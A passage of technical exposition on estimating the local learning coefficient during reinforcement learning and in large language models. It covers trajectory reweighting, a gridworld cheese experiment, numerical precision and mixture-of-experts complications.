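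In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data, so the data shift whenever the weights change. To account for this, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* weights each trajectory (a complete sequence of observations and actions) by the probability of its actions under the candidate policy divided by their probability under the policy that produced them. The weighted average over trajectories estimates the candidate's regret, which is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible.

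The experiment trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in a gridworld. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agents first moved up and left at random, then went straight to the top-left region, and finally learned to go directly to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the LLC estimate rose sharply, as the theory predicts.

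Language-model answers are much longer than gridworld episodes, which makes reweighting old data harder. A trajectory's weight is the product of one ratio per action, and in a language model each token is an action. If each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the log-weight of a 1,000-token answer has a variance of 10. About 22,000 reweighted answers then provide as much information as one answer that needs no reweighting. Generating new answers at every step of the chain would avoid the problem, but generating text takes much more compute than scoring it.

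Kreer and colleagues ran their speed benchmark in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. At the benchmark's nominal step size, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0022, enough to move a weight of 0.5 at about 40 per cent of steps. Rounding therefore probably didn't freeze many weights, though it could at the Gemma study's much smaller steps. The benchmark measured time and memory, so it doesn't show how rounding affects the scores. Running the same chains in 16-bit and 32-bit precision on a small model would test this with little compute.

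**Mixture of experts.** Many recent large models contain blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them, which reduces the compute per forward pass. If only 50 billion of a trillion weights were active for each token, the hypothetical 220,000 GPU-hours would fall to about 11,000. But the sampler would still have to store and perturb all trillion weights. A rarely used expert would get a gradient from few or no examples in each minibatch, while the noise and the pull acted on it at every step. A small change in the weights can also send a token to a different expert, which makes the loss jump. The quadratic approximation doesn't describe such jumps, and Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover them because it requires a smooth, analytic loss.
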